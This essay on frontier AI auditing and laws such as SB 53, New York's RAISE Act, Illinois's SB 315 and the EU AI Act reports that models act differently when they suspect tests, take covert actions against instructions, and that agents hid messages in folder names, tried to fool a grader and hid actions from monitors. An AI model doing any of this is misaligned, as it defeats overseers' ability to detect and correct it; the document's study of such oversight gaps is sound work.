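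> The auditor tested the released model with its standard safeguards on. With four qualifications, the evidence supports the company's claim that the model does not give people without advanced training in biology substantial help with a biological weapon. First, the conclusion depends on the safeguards, because the evidence does not show that the model lacks the ability to help. Second, the auditor could not establish whether the company would detect one person using many accounts. Third, the conclusion does not cover approved research customers, who use weaker safeguards. Fourth, the auditor relied on the company's logs and did not check that they were complete. The conclusion lapses if the company changes the model or its safeguards, or if anyone finds a reliable way around them.

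A stricter auditor might decide that the second point is serious enough for a disclaimer. The company might announce that its model had passed an independent audit, which would leave out nearly everything a reader needs to know. Brundage and colleagues therefore want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance and reasoning. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, while the public could get a redacted version. Redaction is well justified here because a detailed account of how the safeguards fail would help an attacker.

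The closest real counterpart is a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report. But SecureBio is in Anthropic's first tier, with a narrow scope and no right to publish without the company's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

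## Can auditors be independent and capable enough?

Anthropic chose SecureBio and can stop it from publishing. SecureBio may still be rigorous, but a reader of a favourable report written on such terms can't tell whether the model is safe or the reviewer was reluctant to criticise it. Most AI audits so far raise a similar doubt, because the companies picked the auditors and negotiated the terms.

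### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence that these terms matter comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, a random half of 473 plants came under new rules:

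- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives explain the difference better than skill does. Pollution from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest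 plants. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show which of them caused these improvements.

For AI auditors, dependence on companies for access is often a bigger worry than dependence on them for money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), although AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (credit for running them). A company can withhold further access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

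METR and Redwood have acknowledged this pressure. They stand by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

Evaluators given access by developers have still criticised them. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year. Some evaluators also depend less on developers' goodwill. A commenter from Redwood writes under the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be a pity, but that the organisation would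 survive.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic decides who satisfies it. One of its evaluators is Faculty, an AI business belonging to Accenture, which also has a partnership with Anthropic to help other firms adopt Claude. A company can also turn an evaluator away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

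Friendship can also compromise an auditor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Embedding auditors could strengthen the ties. The law professor Lilian Edwards, interviewed by Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The usual remedy is to rotate staff before they settle in, but this removes people who have just learned how the company works.

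Having few clients makes an auditor's position worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each client is worth 10 units to an auditor and leaves if the auditor reports a serious fault. Back-checks cover 20% of audits and catch 90% of the false reports among them, and an auditor who is caught loses every client.

- An auditor with ten clients expects to lose 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 by hiding the fault and 10 by reporting it, so honesty pays.
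- An auditor with two clients expects to lose 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6 by hiding the fault and 10 by reporting it, so dishonesty pays.

Auditors of frontier AI have only a handful of possible clients, which gives them a reason not to report faults. But if a central body assigns the auditor and the company can't dismiss it, the auditor loses nothing by reporting a fault, and occasional back-checks of its work are enough to keep it honest.

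Assigning auditors centrally and paying them from a common pool therefore suit AI well. Random assignment matters less, because a lottery among a few companies and a few auditors will often give a company the evaluator it would have picked anyway. Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but a second AI evaluator would need the same deep access as the first. The two evaluators might also disagree without either being dishonest, since few limits on AI are as definite as a legal limit on soot.

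### Who controls what the auditor publishes

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon backed "editorial independence". Yet two anonymous sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

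Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure would protect secrets, but staff may be less frank in front of a company observer, and a ban on working at two companies at once would waste scarce expertise.

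Evaluators had already asked in a public letter for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. METR published its own conditions during the dispute and accepted that companies may redact material, provided evaluators can say that they did.

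METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much depends on the scope of that concession. METR began the work before its embedded role, under weaker terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It submitted about 100 pages. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said the public would have to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

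Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a good one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would intensify the race the audit was meant to restrain. But the same details are worth a great deal to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

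Even so, the report corrected the public record. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, which had read both versions, told the public that the published one understated the acceleration overall, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known.

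The argument for narrow redactions is that dangerous or valuable details should be kept secret, but conclusions should be public. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction, and any serious disagreement with the company. This is better than letting the company decide, but someone has to choose the reviewer, and Edwards expects redactions to remain "a political and commercial question" whatever the rules are.

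Ajeya Cotra of METR gives another reason for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that researchers are still working out how to judge the risk of losing control of AI, and can't develop standards from the opaque judgement of a few people. A reviewer with confidential access can confirm that a company's summary is fair, but can't replace debate about the evidence across the whole field. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Congress should at least see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

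### Whether the tests measure what matters

An auditor with full access and complete freedom to publish could still get wrong results, for example because models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI studied models that sometimes took covert actions against their instructions. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer, and unawareness made them more common.

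Newer evidence suggests that the problem is getting harder to detect. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do so visibly, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

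Small effects in Transluce's experiment don't guarantee small errors in an audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks its instructions in 5% of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%,

which is barely a third of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong number.

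Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample how models behave when they haven't detected that they're being watched. Steinhardt objects that this reveals problems only after they occur. Both are right, so an auditor needs artificial tests to find problems before they occur and records of real use to check whether those tests were realistic. Evaluators embedded in a company are well placed to see records of its internal use. But METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, so it can't check its tests against the public's use of Claude.

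Auditors also struggle to measure the raw ability of the most capable models. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June METR said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust either. When a model completes nearly all the available tasks, auditors know that its horizon is long but cannot measure it precisely. If a safety framework set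 a capability threshold at 40 hours, an auditor using these tasks could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

METR based its November assessment partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. METR also used interviews and surveys in which staff described large gains from AI, but it found the responses hard to interpret. In its May review, METR had judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

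These figures are precise enough to show that progress has accelerated, but not to enforce a limit on the rate of progress. If companies agreed not to exceed twice the old rate, an auditor could not determine whether Anthropic had complied, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes both compliance and a serious breach.

Tests for loss of control are even weaker. Cotra complains that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may simply have been trained to game it. She still thinks outside auditing is valuable. Her criticism is strongest against audits that certify a model as safe and much weaker against audits that look for faults, because an auditor who finds an agent disabling its monitor can report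 it without a general theory.

### Six people in a large company

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic announced METR's access. Large banks get teams of resident examiners who rotate and have decades of practice. Krell expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own evaluations. His company works in AI security and may gain from a larger market for audits, but the staffing figures support his point. Anthropic had more than 5,500 employees on LinkedIn in July, or over 900 for each METR evaluator.

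A small team is especially likely to miss rare events. If an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions, and six people each read 500 randomly chosen sessions, the chance that at least one of them reads a dangerous session is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. AI tools can search every session and pass suspicious ones to a person, but the auditor then depends on the tools. METR and Redwood have shown that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

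That finding is also the best reply to Krell, because it took only two researchers. A few people can find serious faults if they choose the right place to look. METR's November assessment supports the same conclusion, but it also shows how much access and help a small team needs. It covered only one subject, the acceleration of AI research, and drew on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, roughly 15 interviews with key staff, and a great deal of help from two Anthropic researchers. So a small team can audit a single question but not a whole company. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and says Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

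Chiodo thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. He adds that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Finding suitable auditors may be difficult because AI companies compete for the same specialists. If only five organisations could do the work, and each could serve only one company at a time, auditing five companies would leave nobody free for back-checks.

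The wider profession is also young. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, or checking AI systems for others, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. It reports that proponents hope professionalising the field will help. Professional standards could set a minimum level of competence, as they do for accountants, but they can't certify skill in methods that nobody has developed yet. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding governments' own capacity to evaluate AI. Public money would help train more people and give them employers other than the companies they may later audit.

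### What follows a bad finding

In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator that could punish a plant or shut it down. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear, and they cut their pollution the most. An embedded evaluator at an AI company can publish a finding or take it to the board, but can't order anyone to act on it.

Because of this gap, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objects that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She says they need "a complementary suite of tools" and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Gyges says more bluntly that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

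In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of ability that the company sets to alert it before the real danger arrives. Cotra, giving her own reading, went further and said that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, but neither judgement bound Anthropic to do anything.

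In response to METR's report, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood, along with new safety measures. Amodei announced the delay to the next Claude model 25 days after the report. The report may have contributed to the delay, although nobody outside the company can tell what Amodei would have done without it. Publicity works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety and expects others to notice the finding, and a company with less to lose could acknowledge the finding and change nothing.

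A stronger contract could narrow the gap, for example by requiring the company to answer each serious finding publicly within 30 days, or to suspend a training run while its board considers an urgent warning. But only the state can impose a remedy on a company that no longer agrees to it. The company could end or renegotiate the contract when it became inconvenient, much as Anthropic removed its safety framework's pledge to pause.

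Bogen and her colleagues also warn, in a September 2026 CDT paper, that industry proposals for assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. They warn, too, of capture and of rules that shield large companies from competition. Most of the work that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced deals with misaligned models, monitoring and weapons, which fits the first concern. An auditor could complete all of it without checking whether an employer's use of the model discriminates against some applicants.

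Specialists in biological weapons would be a poor choice for that question anyway, and outsiders can investigate some everyday harms without a company's permission. Bogen, for example, co-wrote earlier research showing how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes. Legislators or the public might mistake a clean audit for catastrophic risk for proof that a product is safe in general. Naming the harms an audit didn't cover would make that mistake less likely, but the other audits would still need funding.

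### What contracts, law and science can each fix

Better contracts could solve most of the dispute over publication. They can limit redactions to defined kinds of information, let evaluators disclose and contest redactions, guarantee private interviews, and stop a company from dismissing an evaluator early over an unwelcome finding. They can also provide funding for larger teams. Anthropic's terms with METR already include several of these protections, so other companies would struggle to call them impractical.

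Full independence requires legislation, because under a contract the company still chooses its auditor, however generous the terms, and it can avoid an audit by refusing to sign. Legislators could have a public body assign auditors and fund them through a levy on every frontier company, let officials read the unredacted findings, and empower a regulator to order a remedy.

Auditors still lack a test that models don't recognise, a reliable measure of ability on tasks longer than 16 hours, and a sound method for judging the risk of losing control. Contracts and laws can't supply these. They require research, which governments can fund without being able to set when it will succeed. Until it does, an automatic penalty for failing a capability test would punish some careful companies and miss some reckless ones. Legislators can begin with facts auditors can already establish, such as whether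 a company reported an incident, followed its own procedures or fixed a flaw it knew about.

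## What do existing laws require?

Three American states and the European Union already regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. California's SB 53 was the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share much of its wording. All these laws require developers to manage the risks, document how they do so and report serious incidents, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bills in Congress would require audits and testing, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that none had become law.

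| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or chosen by the European Commission |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
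| **Duties before or at release** | Follow a published safety framework; publish a summary of risk assessments | Same | Same, but the framework duty starts in 2028 | Test the model, reduce serious risks and secure it |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
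| **Outside audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | No general audit; the Code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

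A training operation is a single step of arithmetic. The state laws also count the operations a developer uses to modify a model after its initial training. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents, but the main penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers.

### How SB 53 makes promises enforceable

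In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models the company uses internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what should happen when a model crosses one.

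The company must then comply with its own framework. This is the strongest part of SB 53, because California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the kind of commitment companies made voluntarily in Seoul in 2024. But the company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later.

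When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This duty covers models that customers never see, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack. The public can't obtain the summaries sent to the office, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

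SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections raise q, the chance of detection in the two-company game.

Assessments differ on whether California's SB 53 goes far enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by a group that campaigns for AI rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more positive, arguing that annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a continuous feedback loop. Both descriptions fit the statute, but the companies supply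 nearly all the information in that loop.

### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

The reporting duty depends on what counts as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 first defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must then report an incident if

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills a person
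- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could be reportable only as deception. The agents hid messages in folder names and looked for ways to fool the grading program. ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive a grader, not OpenAI's monitors, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law should make clear whether an incident that alarmed the industry this much has to be reported. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

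California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Neither deadline helps while a company is unaware of the problem, and OpenAI's monitoring took nine days to detect the attack that began on 10 July.

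### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office, which large developers will pay for, within the state's Department of Financial Services. Each large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact for the office, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

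The office's power to make rules matters more, because it lets New York tighten its reporting rules without passing another law. The office may consider requiring developers to publish further information, including about what followed an incident. In California, a state department reviews the definitions of covered models and developers each year, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

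The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have affected the race more directly than the final law does. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that the final law does not include.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another two days later, so all three states had legislated before the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence that legislatures can act before a crisis, at least when they require fairly little.

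Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit will work:

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year.
2. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
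3. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
4. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
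5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. The shift also partly addresses ARI's complaint about SB 53, since someone outside the company will regularly look for breaches. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

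The audit covers only the part of the law on frameworks and disclosure, not the separate part on incident reporting. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and need not decide whether the framework is strict enough. If a company promised only to "consider" extra safeguards when a model became dangerous, it could pass by showing that it had considered them.

State officials may not see the full report either. The law gives them a redacted copy and lets them request access to the report, subject to the same kinds of redaction. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently thought they might obtain one, but the law gives them no clear right to it.

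The law does not automatically penalize a company for a bad audit report. But a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an auditor who documents a breach gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such legal backing.

### The EU's duties and powers

The EU AI Act regulates how developers manage risk as well as what they disclose. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce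 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

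The Code asks for independent outside evaluators as well as a company's own tests, with two main exceptions. A company need not use outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often because there are so few capable evaluators. Outside evaluation under the Code covers the model and its risks, while the Illinois audit checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company could do one properly and still fail the other.

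Under another provision, which bears more directly on racing, signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company sets the criteria for "acceptable" but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The Code therefore requires a company to stop in some circumstances, and no state law requires this unless the company's own framework does.

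Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require companies to reduce risks. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

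The main gap concerns models that companies use only internally. The Act mostly does not cover research and development before a company puts a model on the market, and an internal model may never be put on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, but it is less certain how far the Act applies to purely internal models. The American state laws are clearer because they require companies' frameworks to cover internal use, but a company only has to describe and follow its own approach.

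### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires an AI developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 states this explicitly (the final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework.

AB 1405 creates the compulsory tier. It applies to anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains the rules:

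1. **Registration.** The auditor registers with the state's Government Operations Agency, describing its services, qualifications and procedures and listing the California laws it audits against. According to a digest on CalMatters, members of the public will be able to report misconduct through the registry.
2. **Independence.** An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
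3. **The report.** It must give the audit's scope, results, evidence and limitations. It must also propose remedies for any deficiencies, say whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and carry a signed and dated statement of compliance. The auditor keeps the records for at least ten years.
4. **Enforcement.** The agency can investigate an auditor, strike it off the register and refer it to the attorney general.

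SB 813 also lets an auditor ask the agency to designate it as an independent verification organisation (IVO), which means that the state recognises its expertise in assessing AI risks. In setting the criteria for designation, the agency must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the audited company. An IVO may charge that company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. The agency can develop grounds for withdrawing the designation, such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

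Designation isn't a licence to audit, and the state doesn't endorse the models an IVO checks. But a company could advertise that a state-recognised organisation had audited it, and customers may mistake that for state endorsement.

Under SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's analysis suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the wording could help either side. A company that fixed every fault its auditor found could use the audit as evidence that it took care, while a victim could use a report that the company ignored as evidence that it didn't.

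An early draft offered much stronger protection than the final law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and probably to look for a lenient certifier. The final law avoids that danger but gives companies less reason to hire an auditor.

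BSA, a software industry trade association, wanted even less. It welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state AI commission and minimum standards, but called a California-only framework for IVOs "premature". The objection has some merit, because recognised auditors need recognised methods, many of which don't exist yet. But the law requires the agency to draw on existing standards and revise its criteria as methods improve, and the agency can do that more easily if it has already started.

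Newsom brought parts of the timetable forward with Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September.

| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Mondaq's analysis gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely, because the analysis also says the order moved deadlines by about a year. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

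California will have a list of recognised auditors by the time Illinois requires developers to use an auditor. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but creates no body to certify it, so companies may cite a Californian designation as evidence. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. It is by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

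### Compliance so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little evidence on whether companies obey it. The fullest study is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on how California should implement the law. Singer and colleagues argue that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to check the companies' claims, and that the resulting evidence will help legislators write better rules later.

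That argument is about what the law could do and doesn't show that companies comply. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Both are necessary for the verification mentioned in their title. Several contributors now have a stake in how the law works: one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

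From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Because there are only a few large developers, even a total would be informative, but a low total could mean that models are safe, that incidents are poorly detected or that the definition of an incident is narrow.

An early dispute shows that the duty to follow a framework may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it had complied. The two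 sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because clear promises make them easier to sue.

Enforcement in the EU is newer still. The Commission will usually begin with a request for information, which does not mean that it has found a breach. It can still fine a company that responds with incorrect or misleading information.

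### One framework for the law, another for practice

A company can also limit its legal exposure by writing two frameworks, as Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as proof that it will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He expects that a company less interested in safety could game required risk reports in the same way.

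When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. This is a reasonable, though limited, explanation for keeping the two separate. A company that could be fined for every promise it broke might promise only the minimum, and a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher.

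But keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework weakens SB 53's best feature. The attorney general can enforce the framework, while Anthropic can change its voluntary policy without the public justification that SB 53 requires. From 2028 an Illinois auditor will also check the compliance framework, so Anthropic could pass the audit without anyone examining the voluntary policy, which its staff treat as the real one.

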